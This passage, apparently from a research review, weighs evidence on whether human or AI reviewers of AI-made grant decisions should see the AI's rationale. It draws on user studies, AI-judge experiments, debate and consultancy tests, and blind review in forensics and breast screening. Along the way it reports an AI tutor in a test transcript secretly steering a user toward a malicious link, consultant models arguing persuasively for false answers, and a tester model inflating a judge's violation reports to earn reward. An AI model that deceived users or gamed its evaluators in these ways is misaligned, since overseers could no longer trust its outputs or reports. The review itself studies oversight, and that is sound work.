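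With quotations alone, people did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and judgements helped them more when the AI was right, but they did about 16 points worse when it was wrong (p < 0.001). This harm persisted when the researchers offered accurate raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay, whereas a bonus had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. When people saw only the AI's overall judgement, the harm was smaller and not statistically significant, which gives verdict-first review some support.

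The benefit of the quotations is less certain. Of the nine displays, only the one with quotations clearly beat working alone (p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons, a result that strong would appear by chance roughly one time in five. Overall accuracy with this display also did not differ significantly from accuracy with the display of reasoning and judgements. Search results without selected quotations made hardly any difference (68.7%), perhaps because people had to read so much. The two opposing arguments neither caused overreliance nor helped (64.9%).

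In a later round, raters from the same pool had more experience of the task, and quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and seeing the full output, including the AI's confidence, reduced it to 70.0%. Some of the rise in unaided accuracy may have come from weaker raters dropping out, since raters were not randomly assigned to practise. But grant reviewers apply the same rule every day, so they probably resemble the later raters more than the earlier ones. An office that measures a gain in the first month should measure again in the sixth, because the gain may fade as reviewers gain experience.

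### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues also tested dividing the work between the AI and people. They accepted the AI's judgement when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, about 11 points better than the AI. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

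When people also had the quotations, the figure rose to 91.3%. Part of that second gain probably came from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part before. In the final round, the combination reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who had quotations. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the result might be worse on new ones.

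This method could save a grant office a lot of reviewing, but it depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. In Simpson and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 made the same seven spacecraft-crew errors on every rerun. A confidence measure based on agreement between runs would have shown full confidence in all seven, so no person would have seen them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that this problem can be severe. The study tested confidence-based routing on 952 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and routing raised this to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On 85 questions, people's majority answer was right and the model's was wrong, but the system sent only nine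 of these to people. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

A city that reviews only low-confidence cases would therefore still need to check a random sample of the confident ones.

### Law students checking court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to rule application. When a company sues over an unpaid debt it has bought and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a contest. California law requires, among other things, that the complaint give the date of the last payment, that evidence in a sworn declaration support that date, and that the company have sued within four years of it.

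Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check more than a dozen points in each file, and the files average about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

The researchers' AI assistant takes the legal requirements one part at a time. For each part, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, and GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables. Software discards any that it cannot find in the original file. The model then uses the rest to write "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short explanation, and each citation links to the highlighted page.

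Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed real files, with up to ten minutes for each. They were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, and both groups had the full file and a checklist of the requirements. Average accuracy on a requirement was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms). Students with the assistant also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

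Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. It rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and the four-year limit, and from 86% to 95% on the balance of the debt. The improvement was not statistically significant on the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

Assisted students improved mainly by reporting fewer defects that did not exist. The published rates imply that unaided students caught 67 of 89 defects and reported about 140 false ones, while assisted students caught 75 and reported about 75 false ones. An unaided student who couldn't find a date in the file may often have concluded that it was missing, and a link to the right page would prevent that mistake. Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students caught concerned a single requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it originally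 claimed.

### Why the court study counts against hiding everything

Unaided students were slower and less accurate than assisted ones, and less accurate than the assistant alone, which averaged about 93%. On these files, an office that hid all the AI's output and let the reviewer's answer stand would have done worse than one that showed everything. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes rather than simply copying it. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but these losses were smaller than the gains from its correct recommendations.

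However, no group saw the quotations without the recommendations, so the study can't show whether the recommendations helped, or whether all the benefit came from the quotations and the recommendations did some harm. The study also had no group that recorded an answer before seeing the AI's.

The study also did not test blind re-derivation in full, because nobody compared the unaided students' answers with the assistant's and resolved the differences. If the students and the assistant made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 17% of requirements. A senior officer who settled more than about 68% of those disagreements correctly would have fewer errors than the assisted students. Errors shared by the students and the assistant would raise that threshold. Resolving disagreements on 17% of requirements would also be a lot of work.

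The students were also new to the task and had more than twice the time that court staff have. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, and Stanford University (2026) has announced real-world trials of AI error checks in the city's eviction cases.

### When the AI writes the questions

In the court study, lawyers and court staff had written the list of requirements. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when the AI decides what to ask. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and gave people the ones where its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined its own answers and theirs into a final answer.

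According to the paper's analysis, people answered these subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But according to its description of the interface, each subtask appeared with the model's proposed answer, so the experiment is not a clean test of the effect of hiding those answers.

On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people using the subtask method were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working alone. The method did not improve people's accuracy when the model was right or noticeably reduce it when the model was wrong. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations and scored 38.3%. About two-thirds of that gain came on questions where the model's main answer was right.

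Splitting the question into subtasks helped for some tasks. On 20 questions that required people to look up and combine several facts, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without. These lookups resemble the separate fact questions that a grant reviewer would answer.

The subtask method produced no correct judgments on the 17 deception transcripts, while unaided majorities judged nine correctly. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

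The sample is small, but the failure is easy to understand. If a grant office let the AI system write the fact questions for the freelancer's case, those questions might also leave out what share of her income came from the client, so a person who knows the rule should check the questions.

### Pointers and conclusions

A pointer such as "See invoices 3, 7 and 14" lets the reviewer quickly check whether the invoices are in the file and how much they are for. If he accepts a conclusion such as "She lost her main income", he has no reason to look at anything. Software can check that a quotation appears in the file, as it did in the court study, but it cannot check as easily that a conclusion follows.

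In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, 162 participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from news articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had three retrieved passages, and some had an AI explanation of whether the answer was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different kinds of errors.

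*Approximate rates, calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance in each group*

| What people had | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% |
| Three retrieved passages | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% |

If a senior officer looks at every disagreement, the passages are clearly better than the explanation, because the officer can correct wrong rejections of the AI's verdict but never sees wrong acceptances. However, the participants who were given explanations could not open the article, whereas a grant reviewer can open the file.

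Explanations misled people less when the sources were easy to open. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and could open the two source documents with a click. People who saw no explanation used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time, compared with 39.5% for people who saw an explanation defending the verdict and 32.1% for those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

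The explanations made people less likely to look at the sources. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw an explanation. With two short documents per claim, this had no clear effect on how often people used wrong verdicts. Checking a 55-page file takes more effort, and a reviewer who has stopped looking might miss more.

The court assistant's layout may explain why its conclusions did so little harm. Each conclusion covered a narrow point, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, and the sentence containing the date appeared directly below it. A reviewer could quickly see whether the quotation supported the conclusion, but could not have checked an overall "approve" against any single quotation.

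A grant office could follow the same principle by giving the reviewer page references for each fact question and holding back the AI's answers until he has entered his own. The links may account for most of the time saved in the court study. If so, this arrangement would keep much of that saving, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Evidence that the AI leaves out

A selection of quotations can mislead the reviewer even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose the AI system shows him the freelancer's invoices to the lost client, with dates and amounts, and he confirms that they are all genuine. If the system leaves out her invoices to other clients, he will probably approve her. An incomplete register misled AI judges in the same way in Shah and colleagues' test.

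The software can select the wrong passages because of how it searches. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the search terms included the AI's own answer, so the software favoured passages that resembled it. A search for "lost main client, income" would likewise favour the lost client's invoices. People who had only passages seemed to do worse than those with the full article on answers that summarised or listed several things, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

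The court assistant avoids part of this problem because its search terms come from the legal requirements. But for each point, the model sees only four or ten pages of the file. If the search misses the page that decides the matter, the recommendation will be wrong and the quotations will appear to support it. Worledge and colleagues report that the search rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used for development. Students could also consult the whole file, but a reviewer with a convincing quotation has little reason to.

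A missing fact is even harder to check, because there is nothing to quote. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested four AI systems on benefit cases that lacked information needed to decide them. Even with the statute and official guidance, the systems averaged 15% accuracy, because they answered yes or no when they should have withheld a decision. Explicit instructions to withhold a decision when facts were missing made them fail to decide clear cases. A procedure built around evidence checklists reached 89% accuracy overall. A reviewer's screen could likewise have a space for each fact the rule requires, so a missing total for the freelancer's earnings would show up as a blank.

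This won't help if the applicant never mentioned a source of income. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on the American food-assistance programme, points out that the submitted documents may not reveal such omissions and suggests that a high statistical risk score can hint at them. An office could use the score to decide when to ask for bank statements or a tax return.

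These experiments give little evidence of how often people notice that a selection is incomplete. Jain and colleagues separated their results by whether the AI's final judgement was right, not by whether its quotations were complete. When the judgement was wrong, the quotations may still have been good, which could be why they did no harm. To measure how often reviewers notice an omission, researchers would have to leave the deciding document in the file, remove it from the AI's selection, and count how many reviewers find it.

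Until someone does, an office that uses AI-selected evidence can at least show the reviewer a list of every document in the file and mark the ones the AI did not cite. In the freelancer's case, the list would include the invoices to her other clients. The reviewer should have to open those invoices before entering a figure for her total earnings.

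## Experiments on AI reviewers: judging with and without the rationale

An office could give the review to a second AI system instead of a person. To hide the rationale from an AI reviewer, the office only has to leave it out of the prompt. Researchers can also give a model the same case with and without the rationale, and the first attempt won't affect the second. This makes the comparisons cleaner than those on people, although most use quiz questions or pictures rather than case files.

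### Answers with and without the reasoning behind them

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models review answers that other models had written. The questions came from two general-knowledge sets and two maths sets, 500 from each. The reviewer received either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that led to it, and had to indicate immediately whether it was certain the answer was correct.

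One of the sets, Natural Questions, includes questions such as when Toyota first came to the United States. The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the questions in this set correctly.

*Reviews of Qwen3-8B's answers, without and then with its reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.*

| Reviewer | Verdicts that matched the truth | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
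|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 81% → 43% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% |

All seven weaker reviewers did worse when they saw the reasoning. The published table makes the harm look smaller than it was, because its "overconfidence" column gives wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. That share is 65.8% for Qwen3-8B, but the model accepted 86% of the wrong answers.

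Claude's improvement is also less useful than it looks, because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong and a reviewer therefore gained by becoming more suspicious. If Claude's rates held for 1,000 grant cases with 50 errors, showing it the reasoning would raise errors caught from about 36 to 46 and false alarms from about 90 to 418.

The size of the effect also varied a lot. In a separate run on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B got 36.6% of the answers right. When it acted as a reviewer, its verdicts were correct 63.4% of the time without the reasoning and 63.3% with it.

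Reasoning from a stronger model misled every reviewer that saw it. Tu and colleagues had six of the ten reviewers judge answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without its reasoning. With the reasoning, Claude's agreement with the truth on Natural Questions fell from 90.0% to 55.8%, and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude caught about 88% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and about 37% with it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong, but they did not test this explanation against others. If they are right, an office that upgrades its AI system may get fewer wrong verdicts, but those may be harder to catch by reading the rationale.

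The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, seem to favour showing the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's agreement as a reviewer rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were right, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 94%. Qwen3-8B came close to doing so, and the number of wrong answers it caught fell from 18 out of 30 to four. On a set of harder maths problems with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, it caught 33 of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 11 with it. (Part of Claude's row for HotpotQA, the second general-knowledge set, duplicates another model's row, so those figures are unusable.)

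Tu and colleagues also tested whether the reviewers were responding to how smoothly the reasoning read. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at its start, on topics such as the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. The sentences had less effect at the end of the reasoning. A reviewer that was checking the answers would have had no reason to change its verdict in either case, because the answers stayed the same.

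These reviewers had no documents to consult and had to judge from memory. They also had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made the smaller ones perform worse than they could have. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), small Qwen models chose the better of two chatbot responses. The largest was about ten points more accurate when it reasoned before deciding, and irrelevant cues such as length swayed it less. However, for judging whether a response was safe, a detailed written rubric worked better than free reasoning (95.3% compared with 87.7%). Safety judgements depend on a written policy, so they are the part of the study most like applying a grant rule.

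### Explanations that contradict the evidence

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a grant reviewer, who has a file to check the rationale against. They gave 14 models an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The image always contained the evidence, and only the explanation given for the answer changed.

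The models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when they saw an ordinary one. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques lowered the rejection rate no more than ordinary ones did. Models accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Generic text that contained no argument for the answer had no such effect, and explanations taken from a different question made the models less likely to accept the answer.

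The models also became less likely to reject right answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues separated how well the models told right answers from wrong ones from how much doubt they needed before rejecting an answer. On average, the explanations made the models more lenient but did not clearly change how well they told the answers apart.

This complicates the case for hiding the rationale from an AI reviewer. Among 1,000 cases with 50 errors, reviewers with these average rates would catch about 21 errors without the rationale and 15 with it, but would also raise about 221 false alarms rather than 120. The office could perhaps get a similar result by showing the rationale and telling the reviewer to be stricter. Cai and colleagues found that such an instruction restored, on average, some of the rejections lost when the rationale was shown, but it helped some models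 far more than others and slightly hurt one.

The more capable models were harder to sway. On a simpler test about objects in everyday scenes, adding an explanation lowered the open-weight models' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 20 percentage points, but lowered it by no more than 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. On the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

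Telling models to answer the question themselves before judging the proposed answer also helped, though less than telling them to be strict. This only partly imitates blind re-derivation, because the explanation stays in the prompt. When six of the open-weight models reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when they answered immediately.

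### A register that calls an outdated document current

A single false fact can mislead a reviewer. Shah and colleagues' test of outdated citations measures this well because they designed it to distinguish actual checking from suspicion that happens to be right.

For each of 48 internet standards that a newer one had replaced, they wrote one wrong answer and two right ones. The wrong answer cites the old standard after it was replaced. One right answer cites the new standard, and the other cites the old standard but concerns a date before the new one existed. They also paired each case with a decoy, an answer that correctly cites an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

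These controls matter because a reviewer that objects to anything old will catch every wrong answer. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old standard when that standard was still in force.

In the main test, the reviewers always had the title, date and abstract of both standards. Shah and colleagues then added a line from a register of replacements. When the register was correct, each of the four reviewers caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. When the researchers deleted half the replacements, the register listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

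*Outdated citations caught, out of the 24 that the register missed*

| Reviewer | Texts alone | Register says "in force" | Register says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
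| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four did better with no register than with a faulty one. They again caught less when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping set of 24 replacements. The true line "no replacement recorded" did almost as much harm as the false one. In a grant file, "no severance pay recorded" could likewise discourage a reviewer from looking for the payment on a bank statement.

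The false alarms that came back with the warning were on the decoys. From the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro had wrongly flagged six of the 48 decoys, GPT-5.5 eight and Claude nine. The register cut these counts to zero, zero and four, because it correctly listed the older standards as current. Adding the warning raised them to six, eight and seven. The reviewers seem to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts, when they should have weighed the two in each case.

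The AI reviewers passed most of the missed citations without comment, so a person reading the reviews would have seen no sign of trouble. This may be partly because the reply form had no place to report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, but the other three models rarely or never did. An office can easily add "the rationale conflicts with the file" to the answers its AI reviewer may give, but it can't rely on the reviewer to use it.

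The test covers one kind of error in one collection, and two-thirds of the replacements had nearly the same title as the standard they replaced. An outdated document would be harder to catch from the texts alone if its replacement didn't resemble it.

### Arguing for an assigned answer

In another line of experiments, called consultancy, researchers assign an AI a right or wrong answer to argue for, and a weaker model or a person decides whether to believe the AI. Researchers have mostly used consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers.

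Early results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judges could not read the text that the questions were about, and they did better with a consultant's one-sided argument than with no help, because it gave them some information about the text. But as the researchers made the consultants more persuasive, the judges became less accurate. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate on every kind of task tested. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors by human judges arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

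Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured judges' accuracy before and after they heard an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 first chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. It then questioned a consultant, the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for the true statement in one run and the false one in another. The judge's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Choosing an answer first did not protect the judge, just as it did not protect the medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. The accuracy of people who heard a consultant did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

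In another version, Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. Judges with the true belief fell from 92% to 75% after the consultancy, and judges with the false belief rose from 11% to 21%. So the argument could move a judge towards the truth or away from it. A grant system would argue for the right verdict much more than half the time, so this effect would do less harm on average, but it would do no less harm in the cases the system gets wrong.

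Adding an opponent does not reliably make AI judges more accurate. With a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Answering fact questions without the draft

In their tests of Chain-of-Verification, Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that models typically answered a question about a single fact more accurately than they had stated the same fact in a long draft. When the models could see the draft, they tended to repeat its claims. Some of a model's errors therefore come from the text it is writing, and the same model can catch them if it answers again without seeing that text.

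Errors in the model's knowledge are different. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model using this method without outside data may confirm its own wrong answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a later attempt to build the checking into the model itself. Training models on worked examples of verification reduced wrong answers with little loss of right ones. Such training could improve the first verdict, but it cannot supply facts such as how much a particular freelancer earned.

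### Missed exceptions and false alarms under written policies

Two recent studies had AI reviewers apply written policies without another AI's rationale. They show how an AI reviewer working alone might perform for an office, but not how a rationale would have changed the results.

In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a checker for corporate loans at the Austrian bank Erste Bank. Claude Opus 4.8 first turned the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy into separate rules. It extracted nearly the same rules in each of five runs, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. It then checked 11 real applications against 36 rules, one rule at a time, much as a reviewer would in an independent fact check.

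The bank already knew of 13 "policy exceptions" in these applications. These are departures from policy that staff must flag, such as a loan without the usual covenants (promises by the borrower, for example to maintain certain financial ratios). The checker flagged 11 of the 13. In one of the two it missed, it recognised the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application listed covenants from an earlier loan. The checker could not tell which loan they belonged to, and did not flag that the new loan had none.

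It also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral. But 106 of the 396 checks, nearly ten per application, ended in something other than "compliant". Some of these concerned the same issue, and others arose because a rule referred to a document that the checker did not have. Voboril says the checker tends to flag too much but did not count the false alarms. All 11 applications had known exceptions, so the test also doesn't show how often the checker would flag a clean one.

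An AI reviewer can do much worse than this. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI tester posed as a customer and tried to get a flight-booking assistant to break any of 20 policies. Ordinary code could detect violations of 16 policies, and a language model judged the other four. Two people who labelled 208 of the model's judgements agreed with each other almost perfectly, but with the model only 39.6% of the time. The share of its reported violations that were real varied by rule: 65% for the rule about mentioning premium options, 18% for disclosing internal prices, 12% for suggesting round trips, and none for asking customers to confirm.

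The confirmation rule applies only before the assistant books, holds or changes something. In one evaluation, the assistant searched for flights 461 times but held or booked flights only nine times. The judge therefore probably misapplied the rule by reporting missing confirmations where none was required.

The tester had been earning rewards for violations the judge reported. Under one training method, reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, and a code-based check confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues then replaced the judge with code for all four policies. A grant office could also use code to check its 90-day limit and income percentage, once someone has taken the dates and amounts from the file.

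### When a second model makes different mistakes

A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports more overlap between models that share a developer or architecture. Some of the overlap may occur because certain wrong answers are nearly right, so good models tend to choose them.

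Using more reviewers helps only a little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found them equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.1 independent judges, with those after the fifth adding almost nothing.

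At a correlation of about 0.2, the reviewer in the earlier grant example would miss 18 of the system's 50 errors instead of five.

Even a different kind of system may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Every system may have read the rubric too literally, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions. If the city's officers all know that "main income" excludes a one-off inheritance but the guidance doesn't mention it, two AI systems will probably make the same mistake, whoever built them.

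An AI reviewer's reading material can matter as much as its developer. Shah and colleagues tested four models from three developers, and all four missed more outdated citations after reading the same faulty register. The office will gain little from a reviewer built by another company if that reviewer works from the first system's summary of the invoices.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of cases with trusted answers. An office could run both systems on its own sample of cases decided from the original documents, and repeat this whenever either model changes.

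## Field evidence: blind second review in forensic laboratories and breast screening

In many forensic laboratories and breast-screening clinics, a second professional routinely checks the first one's conclusion. Some second reviewers see that conclusion beforehand and some don't, so their records show how blinding affects review in practice. Most of the conclusions come from people rather than AI systems, usually without a written argument.

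### Firearms casework

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. A colleague then verifies the work, often already knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020) compared second examiners in real cases who did not know the first examiner's conclusion with those who did. The blind examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of conclusions, and the others for 12.5%.

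Harder cases in the blind group could explain some of the difference, but deference probably explains more. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status, such as permission to testify in court. The odds that an examiner's own conclusion became the official one were also about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners.

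Perhaps the higher-status examiners were right more often. The study cannot settle this, because nobody knew which guns had fired the bullets. It shows that blinding exposes more disagreement, but for the same reason it does not show that blinding prevents mistakes. Scurich and Albright know of no other empirical study of verification in firearms work.

Verifiers who knew an examiner's conclusion have sometimes endorsed a wrong one. In 2023 a testing company sent bullets to about 280 examiners. Three of the bullets had not been fired by a known gun but were hard to tell apart from bullets that had, and 19.2% of the answers about these three wrongly declared a match. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a colleague to verify his conclusion. The colleague knew what it was and agreed without further discussion.

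In Rhode Island, three examiners declared a match between cartridge cases from two different types of gun. According to Scientific American, they had focused on the few marks that lined up and overlooked an obvious difference in shape, and non-blind verification compounded the error. A grant reviewer makes a similar mistake by confirming the date and the quoted rule but never adding up the invoices.

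### Fingerprints with known answers

Fingerprint researchers have measured errors as well as disagreements. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues used pairs of prints whose true sources they knew. Examiners decided whether each pair came from the same finger, came from different fingers (an "exclusion"), or did not allow a conclusion. About seven months later, 72 examiners each judged 25 of their earlier pairs again, without knowing they had seen them before.

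The examiners repeated 68 of their 226 false exclusions, or 30%. Ulery and colleagues estimated from other examiners' answers on the same pairs that a different examiner would have repeated only 19%. The examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared. If a second examiner checked every exclusion blind, both would wrongly exclude 1.7% of matching pairs. If examiners rechecked their own work months later, the figure would be 2.7%.

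The 81% is estimated from separate answers, because nobody in the study verified anyone else's work. Contradicting an error is also easier than correcting it. When examiners changed their own false exclusions on the second attempt, 97 became "inconclusive", 14 became judgements that the print was unusable, and only 47 became correct identifications.

A second examiner also makes new errors. Suppose a laboratory examines 1,000 matching pairs and the first examiner wrongly excludes 63 of them, about the rate in this study. The second examiner would repeat 12 of those errors and contradict 51, but would also wrongly exclude about 51 pairs that the first had not. A laboratory that always adopted the second answer would end up with as many false exclusions as before. To reduce them, someone would have to work out which examiner was right when the two disagreed.

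The figures also show how much the examiners' errors overlap. A second examiner wrongly excluded 19% of the pairs that the first had wrongly excluded, but only 5.5% of the others. The correlation between their errors is about 0.14, close to the 0.12 between people and the AI in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

Examiners often disagreed when neither had made a clear mistake. Almost all identifications were correct, but when an examiner had rated the comparison difficult, other examiners made the same identification only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for easier comparisons. Most disagreements were about whether the prints contained enough detail for a conclusion, and the profession has no numerical standard for that. A city that leaves "main income" undefined would have the same kind of disagreement.

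### Houston's blind verifications

The Houston Forensic Science Center uses blind verification in a small share of its firearms cases. From November 2015 to the end of 2018, examiners completed 40 blind verifications. In eight of them, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to consult each other. With so few cases, the long-run rate of disagreement could be from about 10% to 35%.

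In a consultation, the examiners explain their reasons until they agree. If they can't, a third examiner analyses the evidence independently. Hundl and colleagues report that this never happened in the 40 cases. *Blind testing in firearms*, a later paper on the programme, dates the formal policy for resolving such conflicts to 2018, so the policy did not govern the earliest cases.

The lack of unresolved conflicts doesn't show that the examiners settled on the right answers. One examiner may have pointed out a mark the other had missed, or a junior examiner may have given way to a senior one. Hundl and colleagues do not say whose conclusion prevailed. The examiners also knew they were taking part in a blind verification, so they may have taken extra care.

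### Blind second readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides far more cases, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. The screening software can hide the first reader's opinion by displaying only the word "Entered".

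*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision with 736,701 women whose second reader could.

| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Readers disagreed when the first chose recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
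| Women with cancer detected after arbitration | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

The difference in cancer detection could easily be due to chance. Screening also found about 82% of cancers in both groups, counting any that doctors diagnosed within the next three years as missed. But about 200 fewer women in every 100,000 were recalled when the second reader was blind.

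Blinding may not fully explain that result. Most centres used only one of the two methods, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%). The second reader's decision could not have influenced them, because they made theirs first. However, recall was also lower with blind second readers at six centres that used both methods.

The likely mechanism is arbitration. When the first reader wrongly recommends recall and the second reader copies that decision, most centres recall the woman without further discussion. A blind second reader is more likely to disagree, which sends the case to an arbiter who can cancel the recall.

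Second readers copied decisions to recall but not all-clears. When the first reader had chosen recall, a second reader who could see that decision was about five percentage points more likely to choose recall than a blinded one. When the first reader had not, the second reader chose recall about 2.3% of the time on women's first screens, whether blinded or not. Because seeing an all-clear did not stop second readers from raising concerns, blinding could recover few missed cancers.

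### What happens to the disagreements

The effect of blinding the second reader depends heavily on the rule for disagreements. According to Cooper and colleagues, a Dutch screening programme recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. Blinding raised the share of cancers that screening caught from 75.5% to 83.1%, and false recalls from 2.2% to 2.6% of women.

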